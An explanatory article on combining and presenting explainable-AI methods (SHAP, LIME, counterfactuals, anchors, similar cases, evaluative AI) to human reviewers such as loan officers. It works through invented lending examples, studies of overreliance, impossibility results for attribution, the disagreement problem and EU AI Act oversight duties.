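# Presenting several AI explanation methods to human reviewers

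## What explanation methods show and what reviewers need from them

Many AI systems produce outputs that a person, called a reviewer, must accept, reject, correct or investigate before anyone acts on them. For example, a loan officer might review a lending model's recommendation to refuse a loan, or a clinician might review a scan that a diagnostic model has flagged. To help reviewers, researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed many explanation methods, which are procedures that produce information about why a model gave an output or how it behaves. Whoever designs a reviewer's screen has to decide which explanations to show, whether to show more than one, and in what order.

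In an invented example, a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will not repay. The model takes two inputs, annual income and the number of recent credit enquiries (the checks that lenders make when someone applies for credit), and recommends refusal whenever the estimated risk is above 30%. For an applicant with an income of £30,000 and four recent enquiries, the estimate is 40%. The loan officer, who makes the final decision, also knows that all four enquiries date from one week in which the applicant was comparing offers for a single loan, which the data do not show. The officer therefore needs to find out how far the refusal depends on those enquiries. Real lending models have many more inputs, but two are enough to show what each method computes.

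### The methods

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. In SHAP, a common attribution method, the scores come from the Shapley value, a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, the model's average output before any of the applicant's details enter the calculation, and then add the details one at a time. Suppose the base value is 20%. With income fixed at £30,000 and enquiries varying as they do among the bank's applicants, the average output is 26%. With only the four enquiries fixed it is 22%, and with both fixed it is the full 40%. If income goes in first, it gets 6 points and the enquiries get 14. If the enquiries go in first, they get 2 points and income gets 18. SHAP averages over the possible orders,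 so income scores 12 and enquiries score 8, and the parts add up to the output:

20 + 12 + 8 = 40, or in general f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ

where φ₀ is the base value and each other φ is the score of one of the m inputs. The officer sees a chart with one bar per input, each pushing the risk up or down. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores of this additive kind satisfies three properties, one of them being that the scores sum to the output. The practical approximations often assume that inputs vary independently of each other, which incomes and debts, for example, seldom do.

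LIME produces a similar display by a different method. As described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), it generates many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the versions closest to the original more heavily. The reviewer sees a short list of inputs with weights for and against the output. In the paper's medical illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that the weights add up to the model's output. The linear model also applies only to inputs close to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that if the original model is highly non-linear even among those inputs, there may be no faithful linear explanation, meaning one that accurately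 reflects what the model computed.

Attribution can expose a bad model that looks good when judged by accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. LIME showed that its predictions were based on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives, roughly, the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have made it if the income had been £45,000. Software finds such statements by searching for the nearest input that gets a different output, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. For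 this applicant, it might also find that the bank would have made the loan if there had been one enquiry instead of four. The officer needs this second statement, which fits the view of Wachter and colleagues that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more informative than the single closest one.

Counterfactual explanations were proposed mainly for the people about whom a decision is made, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a different result next time. A loan officer can use the same explanation to see how close the case is to the decision threshold and what keeps it from crossing. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that the stated change is sufficient to switch the prediction but not necessary. The explanation also describes only the model, so it does not establish that a higher income would make this applicant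 more likely to repay. Explanations can also be long when the model has many inputs. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) reports that generated counterfactuals often change many features at once, and adds weights to the search to get shorter ones.

Rule explanations state conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) calls such a rule an anchor. It defines an anchor as the shortest list of conditions, all true of the present case, for which the model's output stays the same in at least a chosen share (1 − ε) of sampled cases that meet them. The officer might read that the model refuses 97% of cases with an income under £32,000 and three or more enquiries. But anchors for different applicants can conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for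 whole validation sets with four kinds of model and found conflicting pairs in every dataset.

An example-based explanation accounts for an output by showing a similar or typical case. For a loan application, software measures the distance between the applicant and past customers and retrieves the nearest. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which introduced IBM's toolkit AI Explainability 360, recommends this kind of explanation for loan officers in particular. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes the toolkit's web demonstration, which shows the officer customers similar to an applicant named Robert, along with their repayment outcomes, and highlights the values that match his. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, notes that these methods generally retrieve past cases with the same label as the present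 one. An officer reviewing a refusal would then see similar customers who defaulted but none who repaid.

These are all local explanations because each accounts for one output. A global explanation, commonly a partial dependence plot, describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. To make the plot, software sets every applicant's income to the same value, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this across the range of incomes. The officer sees a curve of average risk against income. At £30,000 the curve would be at 26%, below the bank's cut-off, although this applicant's estimate is 40%. Most people in the average have few enquiries, so the plot does not show the combination that led to this refusal.

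With a what-if tool, the officer changes an input and runs the model again. Setting the enquiries to zero might lower the estimate to 25%, which would change the recommendation to approval. An officer who instead subtracted SHAP's 8 points from 40% would get 32% and wrongly conclude that the refusal would stand. The SHAP score measures how much the enquiries contributed to the estimate, not how far the estimate would fall if they were set to zero. The user of a what-if tool has to think of the right change to try, and the tool will usually accept combinations of inputs that no real applicant could have.

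Written rationales give reasons in prose. Some come from templates. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes an IBM demonstration that runs an algorithm called the Contrastive Explanations Method and inserts the result into a standard text, so the text can be no more faithful than the algorithm. A language model can also write a rationale without a template after the decision. The officer then reads a fluent paragraph about income and enquiries, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches what the lending model computed.

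When a language model makes the recommendation itself, its reasoning trace is the text it generates before giving its answer. The officer sees the steps, in full or in summary, and can check them against the file, for instance to see whether the model mistook the four enquiries for four separate loans. Because later text depends on earlier text, the trace can influence the answer, which an after-the-fact rationale cannot do. The trace may still omit something that affected the result.

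### Presentation

What a method computes and how an interface presents it are separate choices. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* tested two versions of the IBM credit page. The first was a copy of the page, which gives a refused customer, John, a fixed text. The second ran a script that annotated the same text and made it interactive. Both used the same explanation method, so any difference in how people fared could not come from the method. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) later studied a version in which users could also ask their own questions.

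Four arrangements recur in the research on presentation.

- A static display shows every user the same explanations in the same way. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) places the IBM page in this group and calls it one-size-fits-all. In the loan case, an attribution chart and a counterfactual would always sit beside the recommendation.
- With explanations on request, the recommendation appears alone and the officer opens an explanation if it seems worth the time.
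- Staged presentation shows explanations in steps. The order may be fixed: the counterfactual, then the attribution chart, then similar cases. Or each step may wait until the user asks for more, which designers call progressive disclosure. This second form overlaps with explanations on request, but the designer has still settled which layer comes next.
- In adaptive presentation the interface chooses what to show from information about the user, the case or the model's confidence. It might bring up similar cases only when the estimate lies close to the cut-off. One design in Ma's survey explains only the predicted class when the model is confident, and the runner-up as well when it is not.

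An interface can be staged, adaptive, or both. A fixed sequence that every officer goes through is staged but not adaptive, and a single screen whose contents depend on the model's confidence is adaptive but not staged. An interface that chooses the second step based on the officer's answer to the first is both. If an experiment finds that such an interface improves on a static display, either feature could be responsible. To tell which, the experiment needs another group that gets the steps in a fixed order.

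An explanation dashboard is a graphical screen or set of tabs that gives access to several methods. It can be a static display, with every panel open for everyone, or it can provide explanations on request, with each tab closed until a reviewer opens it.

### What studies measure

A bank that pays for explanations presumably wants better lending decisions, but studies record several other things as well. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, describe a framework by the psychologists Hoffman, Mueller and Klein that already kept satisfaction, understanding, trust, reliance and joint performance apart. For the loan officer the main outcomes come to this:

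| Outcome | What it means for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The officer finds the explanation clear or useful, usually by questionnaire |
| Trust | The officer reports confidence in the model or willingness to depend on it |
| Comprehension | The officer can describe the model's behaviour, or predict its output for a new applicant |
| Decision accuracy | The share of the officer's final decisions that are correct |
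| Overreliance | The officer accepts the recommendation when it is wrong |
| Appropriate reliance | The officer follows the recommendation when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong |

The first two are users' reports of what they think, and they can rise even when the explanation is worthless. According to Ma's survey, Ehsan and colleagues had found by 2022 that even meaningless numbers offered as an explanation could lead people, including AI experts, to trust an AI system too much. Some experimenters responded by adding a control group that sees random or uninformative explanations. Without this control group, a rise in trust may show only that people like to be given reasons.

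Comprehension is closer to the task, but an officer who understands the lending model well enough to predict its every output could still not know which of its refusals are mistakes. To catch a mistake, the officer needs information about the applicant to check the explanation against, such as the fact that the four enquiries belong to one search for a loan.

An explanation can also reduce overreliance without improving accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications. An officer who always follows it is right 80 times and accepts all 20 of its errors. Now an explanation makes the officer more sceptical, and the officer overrides 10 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones. Overreliance has halved, from 20 accepted errors to 10, but accuracy is still 80% because the officer has also rejected 10 correct recommendations. A study of appropriate reliance needs to report both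 measures, because overreliance alone would suggest that the explanation had succeeded and accuracy alone would suggest that it had no effect. In lending, a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so experimenters tend to use past cases with known outcomes.

### Legal duties in the European Union

European law will require some of this oversight. Credit scoring that supports decisions on consumer credit or mortgages is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page. Article 14 of the Act, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 14* page, requires such systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that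 output, and stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article mentions interpretation tools but prescribes no particular explanation method, and it sets no limit on measured overreliance. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. A private bank's lending model already in service by 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

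## Arguments from theory: why different questions need different explanations

The theoretical case for using several explanation methods rests on the idea that an explanation answers a question. A loan officer reviewing a refusal may want to know why the model refused this applicant, what would have changed the result, or how debt generally affects the model's decisions. SHAP scores, counterfactuals and partial dependence plots each answer one of these questions well and the others badly or not at all, so a reviewer with several questions would need several methods. Theory gives less guidance on whether to show all the answers on one screen.

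### From questions to methods

Lim and Dey developed an early classification of questions about context-aware applications, which respond to circumstances such as the user's location. According to *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), they gathered people's questions about scenarios involving such software and sorted them into "intelligibility types". Five types concern the system's reasoning: why, why not, how, what if and what else. The others cover its inputs, its outputs, its certainty and the user's control over it.

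Liao and colleagues adapted this scheme to machine learning. They listed existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each could answer. This added two questions to the scheme: what would have to change for a case to get a different output, and what could change without affecting the output. They also added questions about training data, outputs and performance, which brought the total to nine categories, and called the result the XAI Question Bank.

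They then interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM, who supplied 170 questions that users of their products ask or might ask. The nine categories covered 124 of them. Some of the 170 may have come up while the designers were looking at cards that showed the categories, which would partly explain the good fit. The designers were also speaking on behalf of their users. When *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied the bank to people using an AI system, several needs missing from the bank kept coming up.

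Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a guide for choosing methods. In condensed form it looks like this:

| Question | Methods that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How does the model work in general? | Global feature importance, partial dependence plots, a simpler set of rules or decision tree that approximates the model |
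| Why did it give this output? | Feature attribution (SHAP, LIME), anchors, similar cases with the same output |
| Why did it not give another output? | Contrastive explanations, typical cases that got the other output |
| What change would give a different output? | Counterfactuals, nearly identical cases with a different output |
| What could change without affecting the output? | Anchors, dissimilar cases with the same output |
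| What if this input were different? | What-if tools, partial dependence plots |
| How well does the model perform? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction |
| What data did it learn from? | Documentation of the training data |
| What does the output cover, and how should people use it? | Documentation of the model |

The guide draws on surveys of the field and on feedback from five data scientists and XAI researchers, and is meant only as a suggestion. Some entries are weaker than others. For example, it lists partial dependence plots for what-if questions, but these plots show only averages. Several methods appear in more than one row, so a designer could cover every question with fewer than nine methods.

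The same team tried the guide on a planned hospital tool for predicting which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions about it, between three and twelve each. The participant who asked the most questions wanted to know why a patient was at risk, what change in care might help, what had happened to similar patients, and whom the training data covered. She wanted the background on the model so that she could decide when to rely on her own experience instead. One reviewer can evidently have questions in many rows of the table. But the exercise did not test whether participants would read the answers. They were imagining a system, and people tend to give a long list when asked what they would like to know.

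*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* starts from the person's role instead. It arranges explanation methods in a decision tree, with branches for whether the explanation is static or interactive, whether it describes the data or the model, and whether it covers one output or the model's overall behaviour. In its lending scenario, the loan officer sees similar cases, a refused applicant sees which features would need to change, and a bank executive sees a simpler model that approximates the real one. Each role leads mainly to one kind of explanation. A bank could therefore show every loan officer a single explanation without contradicting the paper's title, provided that applicants and executives see different ones.

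The case for showing several methods to the same officer also assumes that the officer's questions vary. The IBM interviews support this assumption. The designers said that what users ask depends on their role but also on how urgent and critical the decision is, and on whether they are learning the system, relying on it routinely or looking at an odd result. One designer of a supply-chain tool said users needed to know why it predicted a late delivery so they could decide what to do next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

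### Three correct explanations of one refusal

Exact explanations can still seem to conflict when they answer different questions. For example, another invented bank approves a loan only if the applicant has sufficient income and low debt. It refuses an applicant who fails both tests. A reference applicant, who passes both and gets the loan, serves as a comparison. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

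The Shapley calculation starts from the reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time. There are two possible orders:

| Order of changes | Result at each stage | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 1 → 0 → 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Debt, then income | 1 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores add up as they should: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

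A what-if tool starts from the real applicant. If the officer only raises the income to a sufficient level, or only lowers the debt, the bank still refuses. Each change on its own has an effect of 0. A counterfactual search finds that both features have to change before the bank approves.

All three results are correct, though they are confusing side by side. The attribution chart assigns half of the refusal to income. The what-if tool shows that correcting income or debt alone makes no difference, and the counterfactual consists of correcting both. They agree because either failure is enough for a refusal, so correcting one still leaves the other in place. The income score of −0.5 is an average over the two orders in which the failures can be introduced, starting from someone who passes both tests. Whichever failure comes first causes the whole loss, so income contributes all of it in one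 order and none in the other. An officer would be wrong to conclude from this score that a higher income would get the applicant halfway to approval.

Now suppose the bank approves a loan if income is sufficient *or* debt is low. If we again start from the reference applicant and introduce the failures one at a time, the first has no effect because the other test still secures the loan, and the second causes the refusal. The average is again −0.5 for each feature, but under this rule correcting either failure would be enough to get the loan. The officer would see the same attribution chart under both rules but would have to give the applicant different advice.

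The example follows one in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020), which compares two decision rules with identical Shapley values. In another of the paper's examples, three features produce a score of 22, and the system acts whenever the score is at least 1. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so the third feature looks the most important. But without it the score would still be 2 and the system would still act. The question "why?" in the table therefore covers two questions, one about the model's score and one about the decision the system bases on it. SHAP, in its usual form, explains the score.

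Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for explaining decisions. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that would reverse the decision if reset to chosen comparison values, such as the average, provided no smaller set within it would do the same. One decision can have several such explanations. For a refusal in real credit data, they list three: the loan amount was above average, the income was below average, and the credit scores were below average. Resetting any one of these would have led to approval.

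A screen that combined such results would need a sentence linking them, such as "either problem alone is enough for a refusal". Averaging the results, or counting how many methods flag income, would lose the distinct information each one provides. For the same reason, researchers who measure how often explanation methods disagree have to check whether the methods were answering the same question.

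### What attribution scores cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem with the two loan rules is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is *linear* if each feature gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model just adds up separate effects of its features. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is often used with neural networks and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

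The theorem concerns how the model's output changes when one feature moves by at most δ in either direction. Suppose a model estimates risk from debt alone, and the estimate is 40% for this applicant and 20% on average. Completeness then fixes the score for debt at 40 − 20 = 20 points. This score doesn't determine whether slightly more debt would raise or lower the estimate, because a model could do either and still have the same output for this applicant and the same average.

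Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. A user looks at the scores and decides between two descriptions of the model, for example that its output rises with the feature (A) or falls (B). *Specificity* is the probability that the user settles on A when A is true, taking the worst case over all models that fit A. *Sensitivity* is the corresponding probability for B. For any way of reading the scores, the theorem gives

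specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignored the model and tossed a coin would get a specificity of 1 − sensitivity. So without more information about the model, nobody can guarantee that reading the scores beats guessing.

The theorem requires that the feature can take values beyond the interval of width δ on each side, and that the baseline includes some of those values. The class of possible models must also contain models that behave in the specified way inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition. The proof needs this flexibility because it keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. The theorem as stated does not cover models built from decision trees, whose outputs move in steps, although the one-feature example applies to them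 as well.

This result is about the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on models produced by ordinary training. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. They moved features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the model responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients (the model's slope at the case) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The experiments did not include tree-based models.

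The theorem leaves several ways of answering the question. If the model is linear, a feature's score equals its slope times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the slope. Gradients are reliable for very small changes. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs also works, though it can take a lot of computation. In one example with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. A what-if tool also reruns the model, but for one change at a time.

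Nor does the theorem make the score of 20 points wrong as an account of the gap between this applicant and the average.

In their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim a different limit, on ranking features by their importance to a whole model. When two features are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio tend to be, retraining a model from a different random starting point can reverse their order. They argue that no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same across retrained models and put every feature in order. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable ranking but leaves some features tied. Applying a second ranking method to the same model would not solve this problem. The preprint needs some caution because they say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although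 SHAP has both.

### Choosing a second explanation

If an attribution chart leaves a gap, a designer can add a second explanation to fill it. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) offer a procedure for choosing one in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. They worry that people read into an explanation things it does not contain. They cite user studies in which lay people, shown a counterfactual, inferred how much each feature had contributed to the output. A disclaimer could warn against this, but it could not list everything an explanation leaves out. Letting people explore freely doesn't guarantee that they will find what is missing.

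In the first step of the procedure, the designer lists what an explanation includes and what it leaves out. Feature attribution shows how much each feature contributed to one output, but not how features interact or how important they are overall. A counterfactual shows the changes that would alter one output, but not what those changes would do in other cases. The designer also has to judge which missing information users are most likely to guess wrong.

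The second step is to pick another explanation by four criteria.

- *Novelty*: it should add information. A chart of how debt varies among all applicants, placed next to an attribution, would show whether this applicant's debt is unusual.
- *Granularity*: it can give a broader or a more detailed view. In the paper's example, location matters most to a model of house prices in general, while size matters more for one particular house.
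- *Non-redundancy*: it should not repeat much. Xuan and colleagues consider decision rules and counterfactuals largely redundant together, because both describe the feature values that determine the output.
- *Coherency*: the two should share enough context for people to connect them. A counterfactual for one person and a ranking of features over everyone fail this test.

The third step is to measure how well the pair fits together. *Information richness*, H(X), is the amount of intelligible information that explanation X conveys about the model. It rises more and more slowly as an explanation gets longer, because people find the additional material harder to process. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the amount that two explanations share. *Information gain* is what the second explanation, Y, adds to the first:

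IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a counterfactual has a richness of 4. It adds 3 to an attribution chart that shares 1 unit with it, but only 1 to a decision rule that shares 3 units. Some overlap is still desirable, even though it reduces the gain, because people might be unable to relate two explanations that share nothing.

These terms have exact definitions in information theory, based on probabilities, but Xuan and colleagues do not define richness that way. They suggest things to count, such as features, new concepts or length, but give no formula for combining them, so a designer could not calculate the 4 in the example without making up a scale. Richness also depends on what the reader finds intelligible, so it would differ between an experienced credit analyst and a new loan officer. For now, the framework works better as a checklist than as a measurement.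 Xuan and colleagues leave user studies, including a comparison with plain disclaimers, to future work.

The pair they discuss most is feature attribution and a counterfactual. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol gets the highest attribution score. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough to reduce the risk. The counterfactual instead combines lower blood pressure with more exercise. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think cholesterol hardly mattered, and the attribution corrects that impression.

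In the loan example, too, the counterfactual shows that both features have to change, which the two scores of −0.5 do not show. The what-if results also concern the same applicant and the same two features, so they should be coherent with the attribution, but they look contradictory next to it. Shared context is apparently not enough for coherence, and the four criteria do not require the screen to state how its explanations relate.

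Every added explanation also takes time to read. Xuan and colleagues accept this for redundant pairs. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) goes further, arguing that users should see only what is relevant to their task, to avoid overloading them. An IBM designer working on a medical imaging product similarly said that more explanation made it harder to fit the product into doctors' workflow, which mattered most to the doctors. An officer who only has to tell the refused applicant what to change needs the counterfactual and gains nothing from the Shapley values. Decision theory can make this test of relevance precise by estimating how much an explanation could improve the reviewer's decision. Some repetition can still be useful as a check, because if a rule and a what-if result conflict over the same applicant,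 at least one of them is inaccurate for that case.

### Models that people can read directly

The officer in the two-test example could do without any of these displays by reading the bank's rule, which is short and shows that failing either test is enough for a refusal and that both failures need correcting. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build inherently interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. She thinks explaining black boxes (models that are too complicated for people to follow or that their owners keep secret) is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position, arguing that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box and that most developers do not even try to build an interpretable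 model.

This is a strong objection to adding more explanation methods. If officers can follow the model's own calculation, they do not need an approximation that might be unfaithful. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also does not apply to a simple linear model.

Much depends on whether an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box. Cabour and colleagues accept that interpretable models can provide more faithful explanations but report that more complex models have outperformed them in fields such as health and education. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* tells developers to aim for an interpretable model that matches the black box. Developers can find out whether this is possible only by trying it for each application, which a loan officer or outside auditor who receives a finished model from a supplier cannot do.

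A readable model may also leave some of the reviewer's questions open. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that an explainable model's individual decisions are not necessarily explainable. An officer could read all 50 rules in a list and still need software to find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal. The bank's system may also combine several readable models in a way that is hard to follow. Nor would the rules show what data the model had learned from or how often it was wrong. Interpretable models could well reduce the explanation methods on the screen, perhaps to a what-if tool and a few facts about performance, without making all of them unnecessary.

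### Evidence for and against each option

The questions in the table are all about the AI system, but a loan officer's main question is whether the applicant should get the loan. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, bases his criticism of the field on this difference. A doctor making a diagnosis compares the conditions that might be causing the patient's symptoms. If an AI system recommends a diagnosis and explains it, the doctor also has to account for the system's output. Good answers about the output may do little to help the doctor work out what is wrong with the patient.

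Miller describes the doctor's work as abductive reasoning. The doctor notices something that needs explaining, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, settles on one, and reconsiders if new evidence turns up. He cites research in which good expert decision makers looked for evidence on both sides. A recommendation interferes with this by fixing attention on one possibility. In his account, explanations of the recommendation make the problem worse because they usually present only the evidence in its favour. Even a contrastive explanation, which covers why the system did not choose another option, gives no reasons why that option might be right.

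Miller illustrates the alternative with two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces the right answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*. In a lending version, the officer would select "approve", "refuse" or "offer a smaller loan" and see the evidence for and against that choice. Similar past customers could appear on both sides, including those who repaid and those who defaulted. The system would not necessarily recommend anything.

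This changes the reviewer's job as well as the display, because there may no longer be an output to accept or reject. Explanation methods are still needed to produce the evidence for each option, and Miller expects many of the current ones to play a part. If the evidence comes from a lending model that has learned a false pattern, the same mistake will appear among the points for and against, and there will be no recommendation to alert the officer that the model favours one side.

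When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. But the friends were imaginary, and the audience had no decision to make. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. An experiment by Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, gives evaluative AI some support. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than they did with a recommendation-driven design, though they under-relied on the AI slightly more often.

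Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. A large business loan would fit. A loan officer with a long queue of small applications would probably still need a recommendation and a quick way to tell which of them deserve a closer look.

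## Automated tests: where explanation methods disagree and what they miss

Researchers can compare explanation methods without human reviewers by running several methods on the same output, measuring how closely the results match, and checking each result against the model. These tests can show whether a second explanation would add to the first, repeat it or contradict it, but not whether a reviewer would make better decisions with both.

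### How often attributions conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same output, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the output. All but one thought that the scores were not comparable, because LIME returns the weights of a linear model and SHAP divides up the model's output.

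Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, in each explanation:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the k features that appear in both lists.
- *Sign agreement* is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- *Rank agreement* is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
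- *Signed-rank agreement* is the share that match in both position and sign.

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision and k is 3:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | debt (−) |
| 2 | debt (−) | income (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | savings (+) |

Income and debt appear in both lists with the same signs, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 2/3. Neither feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement and signed-rank agreement are both 0. The choice of k matters a great deal, since feature agreement would be 1 with k at 2 and 0 with k at 1. The measures also ignore how close the scores are. If method A scored income at 10.1 and debt at −10.0, and method B scored them at 10.0 and −10.1, rank agreement would still be 0, though a loan officer would learn much the same from either.

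The other two measures apply to any set of features the user cares about. *Rank correlation* compares the two methods' orderings as a whole, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

The experiments covered four datasets: COMPAS (records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, with 20 features), a collection of news sentences, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and decision trees to neural networks. Krishna and colleagues explained their outputs with LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model) and, for compatible models, four gradient-based methods.

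On the news sentences, where k was 11 words, rank and signed-rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, because German Credit has more features and so more possible orders. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a feature agreement of 0.95, while two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

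### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradient × input in 7.0% of the disagreements that involved that method.

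Their reasons had little to do with the case in front of them. In 33% of responses they preferred a method for its theory or its publication date, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. In another 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky for a reviewer, because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately describe a bad model. The developers of the classifier for messages about atheism would not have noticed that it relied on words such as "Posting" if they had rejected the explanation as implausible.

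Of the 19 participants who described their daily work, 14 had seen explanation methods disagree at work. Seven resolved the disagreements with a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. The paper reports these 12 (86% of the 14) as relying on arbitrary rules or not knowing what to do. The other two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The participants all build or study models, and a loan officer would usually have even less basis for choosing between explanations.

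### Why methods disagree

Some conflicts arise because the methods measure different things, which can happen even when both are feature attributions. Suppose a model's risk score for a loan applicant is 3 × debt + 1 × enquiries, and the applicant has a debt of 1 (in some suitable unit) and five enquiries. The plain gradient, which is the model's slope for each feature, gives debt a score of 3 and enquiries a score of 1. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the applicant's value, so debt gets 3 and enquiries get 5. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, although both describe the model correctly.

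This probably explains a pattern in the COMPAS results. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly altered inputs. Gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also uses the feature's value. But each slope method disagreed strongly with each of the other two.

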